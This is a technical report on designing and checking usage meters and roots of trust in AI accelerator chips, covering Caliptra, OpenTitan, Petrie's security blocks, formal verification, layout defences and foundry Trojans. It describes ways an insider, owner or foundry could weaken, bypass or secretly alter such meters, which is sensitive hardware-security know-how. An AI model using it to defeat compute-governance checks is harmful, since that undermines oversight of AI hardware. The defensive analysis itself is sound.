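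The simplest way to sign a report is with a small cryptographic module that holds the key and does little else. Such a module has fewer places for a flaw, but it will also sign a wrong number, so the designers have to protect the path from the meter to the module too. A trusted execution environment can run whole programs, so it might be able to classify the chip's work as well as count it, but its encryption can slow that work down. A separate processor outside the accelerator would avoid the slowdown. It is unclear how much data any of these would need to classify a workload. Counter readings may be enough, or the signing processor may have to inspect the accelerator's memory, in which case it could leak more data.

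The specification also includes a register map, which lists each register's address and which software may read or write it. The owner can safely be allowed to read a usage total, but the total is worthless if the owner can overwrite it. Test connections need the same attention, because the scan chains that a factory uses to read flip-flops could expose a secret key if they still worked after the sale. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Becoming Core Part Of Chip Design*, Nir Tasher of the memory maker Winbond advises designers to treat debug and test ports as assets that may need protection.

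The verifier's access needs limits too. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which let government agencies listen to encrypted calls. Concerns about privacy and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use. A specification that states exactly what a usage report contains, and gives the verifier no other access to the chip, would address some of these concerns.

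Architects also decide who can switch the feature off. They could make it permanent, let signed firmware control it, or leave it to the owner's software, as is common for optional features. They also choose what the chip does when the feature stops working. If the chip keeps running, an owner can disable the feature and claim it broke, so the verifier has to investigate. But if the chip stops, a bug or a lost connection could shut down an honest customer's data centre.

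### Why it is better to plan early

George Wall of Cadence, which sells design software and processor designs, told Semiconductor Engineering that when adding security, it is "always much easier to do this early" than a week before tape-out or two years after the product ships. Adding a meter, for example, takes more work at each later stage. During specification, it means adding a block to a diagram, and in RTL it means writing some extra code and tests. After the RTL freeze, it requires an engineering change order and another round of testing. After tape-out, it requires new masks, which can cost millions of dollars, and chips that customers already own will never have the meter.

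Early planning also improves protection, because architects can still give the feature its own memory, its own wires and a place in the register map that ordinary software can't reach. Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA warns that designers who add security as an afterthought can leave the main entry point open. Adiel Bahrouch of Rambus suggests a compromise for existing designs, a self-contained "secure island" that needs few changes elsewhere, but concedes that this is not the most efficient solution.

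These companies all sell security blocks or design tools, so they have an interest in customers buying early. But academic researchers have reached a similar conclusion. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that engineers who are late to identify what needs protection often have to fix the design after the first chips are made, at far greater cost.

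Architects can keep part of a chip changeable after fabrication by including a block of reprogrammable logic. Geoff Tate of Flex Logix, which sells such logic, says that some customers use it to update security algorithms or to hide them from the manufacturer. It would make it possible to repair a verification feature, but anyone who could load a new configuration could also change what the chip reports.

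### Ready-made roots of trust

A chip designer can use an existing open-source design for the root of trust, the part of the chip that holds the keys. OpenTitan and Caliptra are two such designs, and anyone can read their RTL, test it and build it into a product.

Google started OpenTitan in 2018 with lowRISC, a non-profit company that now maintains it. lowRISC describes several versions, including Earl Grey, a complete chip that sits on the circuit board beside the processor it protects, and Darjeeling, a subsystem for use inside a larger chip. OpenTitan includes an accelerator for the large-number arithmetic behind digital signatures. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) reports that this accelerator speeds up signing. Faster signing would be useful in a location check, where every millisecond of signing weakens the result.

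AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, which is purely an IP block for data-centre chips. According to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project, a company gets RTL and firmware but must supply the block's working memory and read-only memory, the fuses, and a source of electrical noise for random numbers. These parts depend on the foundry's process, so the project can't include them in portable RTL. A verifier who trusts the published code would still have to examine them.

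Once the block is in place, it works roughly as follows:

1. The chip powers on, and Caliptra starts alongside the chip's own start-up controller.
2. Caliptra derives its keys from a secret in the fuses. Its attestation key also depends on the firmware, so altered firmware can't sign with the old key.
3. The controller takes a hash of each piece of code it loads and sends it to Caliptra, which stores it.
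4. When an outside party asks, Caliptra signs the list of hashes.

The result identifies the chip and its firmware but contains no count of operations, so a designer who wanted usage reports would still have to add a meter and a protected path from it to the signing circuit.

Caliptra is small by the standards of an AI chip. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) gives a total of about 1.64 million gates for the full subsystem, with cryptographic circuits taking up about 62% of the area. At four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors. The 585 kilobytes of memory add roughly 29 million more, assuming the usual six transistors per bit. The total would be about 0.04% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

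Verification would require the designer to keep a usage meter's firmware out of the owner's control, which is unusual for these blocks. Roots of trust normally protect a machine's owner from everyone else. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) promotes ownership transfer, which gives the buyer full control of firmware updates. A company securing its own servers would welcome that control, but it could be a serious weakness in a usage meter because the buyer is the party under inspection.

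### Which accelerators have one

Root-of-trust hardware is already common in leading accelerators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND report that describes the H100's version, which includes secure boot, attestation and keys fused into the GPU during manufacture. *Google details Ironwood TPU for large scale inference* (TechBriefly, 2025) lists an on-chip root of trust among Ironwood's features but does not state who designed that component.

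Accelerators that contain one of the open designs are harder to find. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an early report on the project, said Google and Microsoft aimed to put the block in their own chips in 2024. Google (2024) described Caliptra as part of its security architecture for chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs", without naming a TPU generation. Nvidia helped found the project, but that does not show that any particular Nvidia GPU contains the block. Axiado has integrated Caliptra into a chip, but that chip controls and protects servers and is not an accelerator.

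OpenTitan's engineers froze the RTL for the Earl Grey chip in June 2023, according to the project's timeline, and the chip began shipping in Chromebooks in March 2026. Google expected to install it in its data centres later that year. Earl Grey is a separate chip, so it could protect a server that contains accelerators but would not be inside them. According to Google's documentation, a root of trust within the processor is harder to attack than a separate one, because an attacker can interfere with the connection between a separate root of trust and the processor. OpenTitan's Darjeeling version is meant to go inside the processor. In October 2025 the chip start-up Rivos announced that it had securely loaded the initial secrets into a root of trust based on Darjeeling.

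### Petrie's security blocks

A root of trust concentrates security in one place, so an attacker who defeats it may control everything that depends on it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the protection across the chip in thousands of small, independent circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a minor but necessary part of the chip's normal work, such as performing some of the additions or sending data left or right. It does this only while it has permission.

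Permission takes the form of an allowance, a number stored in the block that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise it, the block and an outside authoriser go through these steps:

1. The block generates a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to the authoriser, which might be a regulator or a group of countries.
3. The authoriser signs the number with its private key. The signed message is a licence.
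4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to the allowance.

Each operation that the block permits lowers the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's results become useless. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in an unknown, shielded building, but a chip that needs regular permission will stop without it.

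The public key is part of the circuit, so the block holds no secret for an attacker to extract. But if someone steals the authoriser's private key, the authoriser can't replace the matching public key in chips that already exist. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

Using thousands of blocks is meant to remove the attacker's usual advantage of needing only one success. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks, one by one, without damaging the ordinary logic beside them. Petrie's main aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so an attack that worked on one chip would also have to be repeatable at scale.

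Having many blocks doesn't protect against a design error if they all come from the same RTL, because they all share the same flaw. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip, with different types of cryptography. One variant uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each licence must contain 50 of them, which the block selects at random.

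Petrie estimates the size from a compact signature-checking circuit that Wenger and Hutter developed for devices such as smart cards. It has about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The rest is simple multiplication:

`10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors`

`400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of an H100`

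Caliptra's engine for the same family of signatures has 270,156 gates, thirty times as many. The table shows how much the estimate depends on that circuit.

| Circuit | Transistors | Share of an H100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One security block, as Petrie estimates it | 40,000 | 0.00005% |
| 10,000 such blocks | 400 million | 0.5% |
| All of Caliptra's logic, without its memory | 6.6 million | 0.008% |
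| 10,000 signature engines as large as Caliptra's | 10.8 billion | 13.5% |

The last row is probably far too pessimistic, because Caliptra's engine also creates keys and signatures and has to protect secrets, whereas a security block only checks signatures and can do so slowly. But the comparison shows that the 0.5% figure depends on assuming a very compact circuit. That figure also leaves out any extra wiring, and Petrie acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate the physical design.

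The proposal is a paper design with no test chip. Petrie thinks adding IP blocks is routine for chip designers, but that this feature would need substantial support from the leading ones. A fault in the blocks could stop legitimate work. The chip would also send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers in total, which could worry operators of data centres with no outside connection.

The blocks also restrict what the owner can do, which a usage report would not. Ansari nevertheless classes them as a form of metering, because the allowance falls with use. That is true in a limited sense, since an authoriser can work out from the number of licences it has issued the most that a chip can have done, but not how much it did or what the work was. Petrie mentions a signed log of each block's activity only as a possible future extension.

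Ansari compares the blocks with two alternatives for metering. A single guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure is easier to protect physically, but all metering depends on it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. Adapting the existing performance counters is the cheapest option and the weakest against a determined owner. Ansari favours adapted counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for international verification. That division seems sensible, although Ansari says on-chip metering as a whole still needs research and development.

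### Who could alter or omit the feature

An engineer with permission to edit the RTL could weaken a meter without removing it, for example by leaving one type of operation out of the count, and the error would look like an ordinary bug. A company could also openly drop the feature to save time or chip area, unless a law or contract required the feature.

Suppliers of IP blocks have a similar opportunity. They often deliver their code in an encrypted form that only design software can read, so the customer can test what a block does but can't inspect all of it. The design software, which turns the RTL into gates and now includes AI models, is a third possible source of changes. OpenAI (2026) says its own models accelerated work on its Jalapeño chip, which went from design to production in nine months. A verifier that distrusts the designer would have to ask how the company checked any RTL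 a model had written.

A change at this stage reaches every chip made from the design, because the netlist, the layout and the masks all derive from the RTL. An owner who tampers with finished chips, by contrast, has to work on them one at a time. Later equivalence checks won't detect altered RTL, because they only test whether the gates match the RTL they are given.

Open designs help here, because rival countries can read the same code. But publishing the code doesn't prove that a chip contains it. CHIPS Alliance advertises Caliptra as customisable, so a verifier would need to see the company's final RTL and compare it with the public version. Petrie also calls for audits of both the final design and the manufactured chips.

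### Checking the logic before manufacture

Code review is the most basic defence. Engineers read each other's changes before accepting them, and the project keeps a record of who changed what. Kelly writes that a new version of Caliptra must also complete its verification plan and pass automatic checks for coding errors and for signals that cross unsafely between parts of the chip with different clocks or resets. Caliptra publishes its tests and coverage reports, so outsiders can look for gaps. Review works best against mistakes, because a skilled insider would try to write a change that reviewers find reasonable.

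Simulation tests what the design does, whatever its designers intended. The OpenTitan project runs more than 40,000 tests every night and reports coverage above 90%. Coverage measures how much of the design the tests have exercised, so 90% coverage does not mean that the design is 90% correct. Random tests are unlikely to find a circuit that reacts only to a rare input. If the trigger were a single 64-bit value, a simulator trying a billion random values a second would take almost 600 years on average to find it.

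Testing is still useful after a design looks finished. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that work on engineering and production chips led to several hardening measures for future versions of OpenTitan. Caliptra's engineers are also still adding tests. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes expanded checks of version 2.2's encryption engine, random-number logic and processor core.

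Formal proof covers every possible input, so it doesn't miss rare ones. For a usage meter, an obvious property to prove is that the count never goes down. The two-bit counter that Greaves uses as an example would fail because it goes from 3 back to 0. A 64-bit counter fails for the same reason, even though it would take centuries to reach its limit. The designer could make the counter stop at its highest value, and the proof would then succeed. If the specification allows an authorised reset, the property has to include that exception, and a badly worded exception could allow other resets.

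Formally verifying a design gets harder as the design grows, which is a good reason to keep the security parts small. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that engineers could realistically be more confident in a small cryptographic module than in a larger trusted execution environment, and that formal verification could rule out some known classes of attack.

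Information-flow checks trace how data can move through the logic. An engineer labels a value, such as the private key, and the tool finds everything that value could influence. If the key can affect a register that the owner's software reads, the tool flags it. The engineer can also label everything the owner controls and check that none of it can change the meter's settings. Some flows have to be allowed. For example, every signature depends on the private key, and the count should depend on the owner's workload. Somebody has to approve these exceptions, and a verifier would want to read the list.

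AI can do part of this work. In an April 2026 survey, Hasan and colleagues describe its use in identifying what needs protection, writing tests, stating properties to prove and suggesting repairs. They caution that such output is useful only if it runs correctly and meaningfully constrains the design.

They then tried an automated AI workflow on the Nvidia Deep Learning Accelerator, an open-source design separate from Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. They chose one module, which receives requests to read or change settings and passes them to other parts of the accelerator. The workflow listed the module's assets, suggested that it might accept requests from software without the necessary privileges, and wrote tests. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 requests. Thirty reached the parts they were addressed to, 29 to write a setting and one to read a setting, while the other used an address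 not assigned to any part.

The result shows that the module makes no privilege check of its own, but in a finished chip another circuit might block untrusted requests before they reach it. Hasan and colleagues therefore do not claim that anyone could attack a finished chip. If a usage meter's settings sat behind a module like this one, their safety would depend entirely on how another engineer had connected the module to the rest of the chip.

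The study is weaker evidence about sabotage, because Hasan and colleagues did not hide a malicious change in the design to see whether the workflow would find it. Each request's 50 bits hold only an address, the data and two control flags, so the module had no way to check who sent it. A careful reader of the RTL could have seen that without a simulation.

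## Schematics, synthesis and layout: circuits, positions and late changes

RTL can fully describe a usage counter or a signing circuit, but not the electrical noise behind a random number or the fuse that holds a key. Engineers draw those parts transistor by transistor, or buy them as finished blocks, and put them into the layout whole. When they simulate the rest of the chip, they replace each one with a simple stand-in, such as a stream of random bits. A chip can therefore pass all its logic tests even if the real noise source is poor.

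### Circuits that engineers still draw

A random-number source turns electrical noise into bits. One common design is the ring oscillator, an odd number of inverters connected in a loop. Its output flips between 0 and 1, and noise makes each flip slightly early or late, so a circuit that samples the output at intervals collects unpredictable bits. Several common signature schemes need a fresh random number for every signature. If two signatures use the same number, anyone who has both can calculate the private key. In 2010 hackers showed that Sony had made this mistake when signing software for the PlayStation 3. Some newer schemes avoid the danger by deriving the number from the message and the private key.

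The clock generator multiplies a slower signal, usually from a quartz crystal on the circuit board. With a 100 MHz crystal and a multiplier of 18, the chip runs at 1.8 GHz. The clock affects how quickly the chip can sign a challenge and is the only measure of time the chip has on its own. But the owner controls the board, and if the crystal ran slow, a month by the chip's clock would last longer than a real month. A verifier should therefore use its own clock to mark reporting periods.

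A fuse array holds the chip's keys and permanent settings. In one type of fuse, a large current breaks a thin metal link, and in another, a high voltage makes a permanent connection through an insulator. The array's size is fixed at layout, so a chip with 4,096 free bits that burned one fuse per licence activation could be activated only 4,096 times.

Tamper sensors measure conditions such as supply voltage, temperature, clock frequency and light. Attackers sometimes push these outside their normal range to make a circuit miscalculate and skip a security check. When a reading crosses a limit, the sensor can reset the chip or erase a key from working memory. Choosing the limits is probably harder on an accelerator that draws 700 watts than on a smart card, because the voltage dips whenever thousands of cores start work together. Limits narrow enough to catch an attacker's brief disturbances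 would also react to these dips and interrupt honest customers.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives a chip's identity from manufacturing variation. One type uses ordinary memory cells, each built around two identically designed inverters. Microscopic differences between the inverters make most cells tend to start at either 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The pattern differs between chips but stays nearly the same on any one chip. Error correction repairs the few bits that change, and the chip derives a key from the result. The key disappears when the power goes off, so an attacker who opens an unpowered chip will not find it in storage. Tee and Happel's proposal to fingerprint GPUs relies on similar variation but does not use a purpose-built circuit.

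PUFs need a symmetrical layout. If automatic routing gave one inverter a longer wire than its partner, the cells on every chip would tend to favour the same values, and the pattern would identify the design instead of the individual chip. All these circuits also depend on the foundry's process, so a company that changes foundries has to redesign them or buy new ones, even if it keeps its RTL.

### What synthesis removes

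Synthesis software looks for a small netlist that meets the targets for speed and power. It shares gates between functions, moves registers to balance delays and deletes logic that has no effect on the outputs. Wang, Chow and colleagues point out in *Technology-Independent Silicon Camouflage using Virtual Camouflage Front-End Cells* that a design also loses many of its module, signal and register names during synthesis. A register named `usage_total` may keep a recognisable name, but the logic that protects it can turn into hundreds of gates with names like `U48213`, mixed in with gates from other blocks. An inspector who received only the netlist would struggle to find the usage meter, but one who also had the RTL could run an equivalence check on the two.

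Synthesis software can also remove deliberate redundancy. Suppose a designer keeps two copies of a usage total, in case an attacker corrupts one with a voltage spike or a laser, and adds a comparator that raises an alarm if they differ. In the RTL, both copies start at zero and receive the same inputs, so they are always equal. The software may therefore merge them, replace the comparator with a constant that means "equal", and delete the alarm. The equivalence check will still pass, because the smaller circuit gives the same outputs in every situation that the RTL describes, and the RTL doesn't describe physical attacks.

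A ring oscillator has the same problem, since five inverters in a row are logically the same as one. Engineers protect such circuits with a "don't-touch" mark, which stops the software from changing or removing the marked cells. They must keep the mark through every later round of optimisation. A verifier could confirm that it worked by looking for both copies of the total in the final netlist.

### Circuits that the RTL does not describe

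Circuits can also be added to the netlist. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Becomes Much Bigger Issue For AI/ML Chips, Tools*, Mike Borza of the design-software company Synopsys compares inserting scan chains to inserting a hardware Trojan, an unauthorised change to a chip's circuitry. Both add something that is not in the functional specification. Scan chains are legitimate, and virtually all digital chips have them.

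Scan insertion would put an extra switch in front of each flip-flop in the two-bit counter from the first section. The counter works as before while the scan enable signal is off. Turning the signal on links the flip-flops into a chain, and each tick of the clock then moves the bits one place along. A tester can load any value in two ticks and read out the flip-flops' contents in two more.

The RTL has no equivalent of this second mode, so engineers usually hold the scan enable signal at 0 during the equivalence check. The check then proves that the counter still counts in normal mode, but it doesn't cover test mode, which needs separate tests. Engineers can leave registers that hold keys out of the scan chain, though the factory then can't test them as thoroughly.

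Borza expects verification to catch a Trojan hidden in the design files, because the chip would respond in states that the specification leaves undefined. That is plausible if engineers search for such states, but random simulation would probably miss a rare trigger.

Camouflaged cells are another legitimate addition. Each looks like one kind of gate under a microscope but works as another, which misleads anyone who tries to reconstruct the circuit from photographs. Wang and colleagues, who worked for the security company Inside Secure, describe how to add them. The designer puts a placeholder cell in the RTL and marks it "don't touch" so that synthesis leaves it in place. A program then replaces the placeholder with a camouflaged cell made for the chosen production process.

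Their example is a half adder, which adds two bits, A and B, to give a sum and a carry. The camouflaged cell always outputs 0, and an XOR gate combines that 0 with the carry, which leaves the carry unchanged. As a decoy, the program also runs a wire from the sum to the cell, where it has no effect. If an analyst wrongly concluded that the cell passes the sum through, the circuit would appear to compute something else:

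| A | B | Sum | Carry | Real output (carry XOR 0) | Output as misread (carry XOR sum) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The real circuit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, but the analyst would think either input was enough. Wang and colleagues say that an equivalence check should confirm that the camouflaged netlist matches the original. For the rest of the process, they recommend hiding the cell's function from the design software so that it can't optimise the cell away. Later checks then have to rely on the supplier's description of what the cell does. The paper explains the procedure but doesn't measure how long camouflage delays an analyst.

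Camouflage might help export control by slowing down an owner who takes a chip apart to study its meter. Under a treaty, it would hinder inspectors, who may want to photograph a chip and compare it with an agreed design.

### Space, wires and distance

The layout affects how easily someone could add a circuit later or reach a secret signal. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) explain in *T-TER* that adding a Trojan at the foundry requires empty space for its gates, an exposed stretch of an important wire, and a route between the two.

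A chip's layout usually has plenty of spare space. Logic cells typically fill only 60–80% of the places available to them, because the router needs room for wires. Filler cells that do no computing take up much of the rest.

A wire is exposed wherever no other metal covers it. Exposed wires are a risk at the foundry and after the sale, when an owner who opens the package may be able to probe them and read their signals.

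Wire length matters most for wires that carry keys. An accelerator die can measure up to 26 by 33 mm. If the fuse array is 20 mm from the signing circuit and a 256-bit key travels over parallel wires, the chip has more than 5 metres of wire carrying the secret. If the two are 0.1 mm apart, the total falls to about 26 mm. The floorplan fixes the position of the fuse array, so engineers need to consider this distance early. They can't always keep these wires short. In an encryption circuit that Trippel and colleagues studied, the wires carrying the key were orders of magnitude longer than any others, because most of the circuit uses the key.

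At companies that outsource physical design, a partner's engineers may make these choices. The RTL does not specify where circuits sit on the chip, so a verifier would have to examine the layout.

### Filling the gaps

*SALSy* (Eslami, Perez and Pagliarini, 2023), short for security-aware layout synthesis, tested a method of making layouts harder to attack. The method assumes that the design company is honest, but that an engineer at the foundry might add a Trojan and a customer might probe the chip or disturb it to cause faults.

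The method grew out of a 2022 contest in which teams improved the security of sample layouts and software scored the results. Four teams tied for first place with perfect scores by covering the whole design with a single sheet of metal. Eslami and colleagues, one of the four teams, say the sheet gives no effective protection against any of the threats. An automatic security score for a verification feature could also reward a design that gives no effective protection.

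For a real chip they used a more practical procedure:

1. Pack the cells more tightly, which leaves fewer gaps and crowds more wires over the sensitive parts.
2. Widen the wires that distribute the clock, so that they cover more of the cells beneath.
3. Route sensitive wires in the lowest metal layers, and run wider, ordinary wires above them.
4. Add buffers, which are cells that simply repeat a signal, to fill the remaining gaps or divide them into pieces too small to count as exploitable.
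5. Move a few cells by hand if any large gap remains.

They used the last step sparingly, because someone at the foundry could move the cells back.

The 1 mm² test chip contained four encryption circuits, each in an ordinary and a secured version. A foundry made 100 copies, and the researchers measured 20 of them at 100 MHz. The table compares the secured versions with the ordinary ones.

| Circuit | Exploitable space removed | Exposed area removed | Extra idle power | Extra working power |
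| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camellia | 100% | 27% | 15.9% | 2.0% |
| CAST | 95% | 19% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| PRESENT | 100% | 57% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| SEED | 90% | 20% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

The exposed-area figures come from the paper's scores. For PRESENT, the text of the paper gives 43% instead of 57%.

The overhead looks acceptable for a verification feature. A root of trust takes up a tiny share of an accelerator, so even 16% more idle power in that block would barely change the accelerator's total. The evidence on security is weaker. The measurements on finished chips covered function and power. The security figures come from the layout, and nobody attacked the chips. A gap counted as exploitable only if it had at least 20 of the smallest cell positions in a row, and Eslami and colleagues concede that this threshold may be too high, since some Trojans need only a few. They also say that protection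 against probing could be improved, and they considered only probing from the front of the chip.

### Guarding the wires

T-TER, short for targeted tamper-evident routing, surrounds each important wire with guard wires instead of filling the empty space, so that an added circuit has nowhere to connect. Trippel and colleagues argue that filling gaps can't stop the smallest known Trojan, which needs just two extra cells. Even the densest practical filling leaves about 5% of the positions open.

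The designer first marks the important signals in the RTL with a special prefix. Synthesis could destroy those names, so the method turns off optimisation of the marked wires during layout. Software then traces the signals that feed them, because a Trojan could interfere with those instead. It places and routes this part of the chip before anything else, finds every uncovered surface and adds guard wires there. It then locks this part and its guard wires in position, and the usual tools lay out the rest.

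The guard wires also make tampering detectable, because removing or moving one changes its electrical properties. After manufacture, a tester can send a pulse down a guard wire, time the reflections and compare the timing with the prediction for the original layout. In simulation, at most 24 measurements were enough to detect the smallest relevant change with 99% confidence.

Trippel and colleagues tried the method on layouts of an open-source chip. They protected the bit that gives software full privileges on the processor, a signal that a calculation has finished, and the 128 bits of an encryption key. The guard wires covered every exposed surface in all three cases. Power and timing overheads stayed below 1%, and the software took up to 11 minutes to lay out each part instead of 10. The wiring became noticeably denser only around the encryption key, where over 1,000 wires needed guarding.

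This suits a verification feature, where the few wires that carry the key, the usage total and the signal that enables the meter matter far more than the others. It would be a poor fit for a chip on which every wire was sensitive. The study produced layouts but no chips, so no one has shown that the guard wires behave as predicted in a fabricated chip. A designer could also combine the two defences by adding guard wires first and then filling the gaps nearby.

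Both methods need retesting on modern processes. SALSy's chip used a 65 nm process and T-TER's layouts used a 45 nm one, both of which reached mass production before 2010. AMD's latest accelerator uses 2 nm and 3 nm processes, according to Wong and colleagues. Newer processes have stricter rules about the width and position of wires, which could rule out some of SALSy's steps. SALSy's team already dropped several of its contest techniques when it moved from an open-source 45 nm library to a commercial 65 nm one. Some of the newest processes put wiring on the back of the chip, which SALSy does not cover.

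### What sign-off can miss

The checks before tape-out mostly compare one version of the design with another, or with a set of rules. They are good at catching accidental errors, but each has gaps that matter for a verification feature.

| Check | What engineers compare | What could still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | RTL with the netlist, then each netlist with the next | Sabotage already in the RTL, lost redundancy, unexpected behaviour in test mode |
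| Layout versus schematic | Connections in the finished shapes with the netlist | An extra circuit that is in both |
| Design rules | Shapes with the foundry's geometric limits | Any circuit drawn within those limits |
| Timing | Delay along each path with the length of a clock tick | A signing circuit that takes more ticks for some messages than for others |

The last row matters for location checks, which work best when signing takes a constant time. Timing analysis confirms that signals arrive within each clock tick, but not that signing always takes the same number of ticks.

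A supplier of finished blocks may give the designer only a block's outline and pin positions, and let the foundry insert the real shapes later. The designer's software can then confirm that the right wires reach the right pins, but it can't check the inside of the block. Fuse arrays and random-number sources often come from outside suppliers, so a verifier might need separate access to the parts it cares about most.

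Sign-off results also depend on the engineers who run the checks, because they choose the settings, decide which parts to treat as black boxes and approve exceptions to the rules. A verifier that distrusted the designer would learn little from a report that every check had passed. It would need the files, settings and list of exceptions to repeat the checks.

### Late changes and spare cells

Engineers sometimes find a fault after the RTL freeze, or even after the first chips arrive. Wong and colleagues describe two kinds of engineering change order. One repairs a logic error by connecting spare cells already in the layout, which needs new masks only for the lowest metal layers. The other resizes or replaces cells to fix a signal that arrives too late, and it may need a full set of masks.

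Version numbers usually show how much has changed. The first chips are A0, a small revision is A1, and a large revision, which repeats most of the design process, is B0. Engineers can test a repair on a finished chip before paying for new masks by cutting and adding wires with a focused ion beam. A revision that changes only the metal layers can also save manufacturing time if the foundry has kept some wafers with finished transistors but no wiring.

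A small change can greatly improve a verification feature. Suppose engineers discover that the owner's software can pause a usage counter by setting a control bit. They could disconnect the bit and wire the counter's pause input permanently to "off", which takes no new gates. Letting approved firmware still pause the counter might take only one or two spare gates.

An equally small change could disable the meter. The usual equivalence check between the RTL and the netlist might not reveal it, because a saboteur with access to both could alter them to match. A verifier would want the record of late changes and the RTL from before and after each one.

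Spare cells can't supply a large new block, because there are too few of them and they are scattered across the chip. Extending Greaves's two-bit counter to 64 bits would take about 250 gates, including 64 flip-flops, because each bit after the second needs four gates. A fast design would need more. Engineers might be able to build a counter of this size from spare cells if the chip had enough spare flip-flops near the signals they wanted to count. The compact signature-checking circuit in Petrie's proposal has about 9,000 gates, and the full Caliptra subsystem has about 1.64 million.

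Even with enough spare gates, engineers would have to connect them through metal layers that are already crowded, and the long wires would slow the circuit down. They also cannot turn spare logic gates into a fuse array or a large block of memory. If the architects left the root of trust out of the floorplan, adding it means making room for it, repeating much of the layout and buying a full set of masks.

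Spare cells also conflict with the gap-filling defence. SALSy's scoring counts unconnected cells as exploitable space, because someone at the foundry could replace them with a Trojan. Removing this space would make a layout harder to tamper with but also harder to repair.

### Nvidia's Blackwell mask change

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, unveiled in March 2024, gives a rough idea of how long a late change takes. On August 4, *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) reported a rumour that Nvidia had to redesign the chip's top few metal layers and the small bridge dies that connect its two halves. It described the rumoured redesign as a primary cause of a delay of several months.

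Nvidia has confirmed less than that. On August 28 it said it had changed a Blackwell mask to improve yield, the share of chips that work. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says "Blackwell" GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* (2024) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying the change was complete and "there were no functional changes necessary". Nvidia planned to increase production in its fourth fiscal quarter, which began in late October. That month, in a Reuters story carried by Business Standard, Huang blamed a design flaw, saying that it was entirely Nvidia's fault and that TSMC had helped fix it.

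SemiAnalysis, which published the August report, moved its estimate for the start of production from the middle of the third quarter of 2024 to the middle of the fourth. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia's Blackwell fix to bust out billions in Q4* describes this as effectively a three-month delay. That is about as long as one extra fabrication run, for which Wong and colleagues allow 8–12 weeks from tape-out to the first chips. The comparison is approximate because Nvidia has not said when it found the flaw or how long the redesign took, and packaging problems at TSMC also held back supply.

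The delay was also expensive. The Next Platform reports that Nvidia wrote off $908 million that quarter, mainly for failed Blackwell parts. Few companies would accept a similar delay just to add a usage meter, unless a law or a large customer required it. Adding a meter would probably take longer than Nvidia's yield fix, because a meter changes what the chip does. Engineers would have to write and test new RTL before ordering the masks, which the yield fix did not require.

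## Masks and fabrication: what a foundry could change and how the chip can be checked

A foundry is a poor place to add a verification feature because it receives the shapes of a chip's circuits without a description of what they do. The layout file doesn't mark which polygons form a usage counter or which wires carry the events it should count. A plain 64-bit counter would be roughly 1,000 transistors among the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Even if the foundry's engineers found the right wires, they would have to fit new gates into a finished layout, and they would have no tests for the new circuit and no firmware to read it.

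For the same reason, a foundry could not easily enforce rules about the designs it receives. If a government told foundries to refuse any accelerator without a usage meter, their engineers could not easily confirm from the shapes that a design had a meter and that the meter counted correctly. They would have to take the designer's word for it or ask for the RTL.

Damaging a feature is easier than adding one, since a very small change may be enough. The designer also sees little of what happens after tape-out. The mask pattern is intentionally different from the layout, and the designer normally receives nothing more until the wafer or chip is finished. According to Trippel and colleagues, in 2005 the US government identified the untrusted foundry as the most significant weakness in the microelectronics supply chain.

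### What a foundry could change

Researchers divide malicious changes at a foundry into three classes, and each could affect a verification feature:

- An additive change puts in extra components or wiring, such as a circuit that stops a usage counter under some rare condition.
- A substitution change replaces existing logic, which could make a counter record fewer operations than the chip performed.
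- A subtractive change removes components or wiring, which could leave a key store without part of its protection.

Researchers have shown that someone with access to a finished chip layout could alter it. Most published defences deal with changes that add circuitry. In 2019 Trippel and colleagues described the other two classes, substitution and removal, as largely unexplored, although researchers have recently used imaging to study substitution closely.

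An attacker could alter a chip's design without running the foundry. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who intercepts the layout file on its way to the foundry, one who breaks into the foundry's storage, and a single employee with access to the files. It excludes a foundry that is malicious as a whole and can change anything, on the grounds that no practical defence would work against it.

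An attacker at a foundry also has limited space and time. Trippel and colleagues point out that the designer would notice a larger chip, so any added circuitry has to fit into the existing area. Moving circuits to make room could upset the chip's timing, and the foundry's schedule, usually about three months, may not leave enough time to do it.

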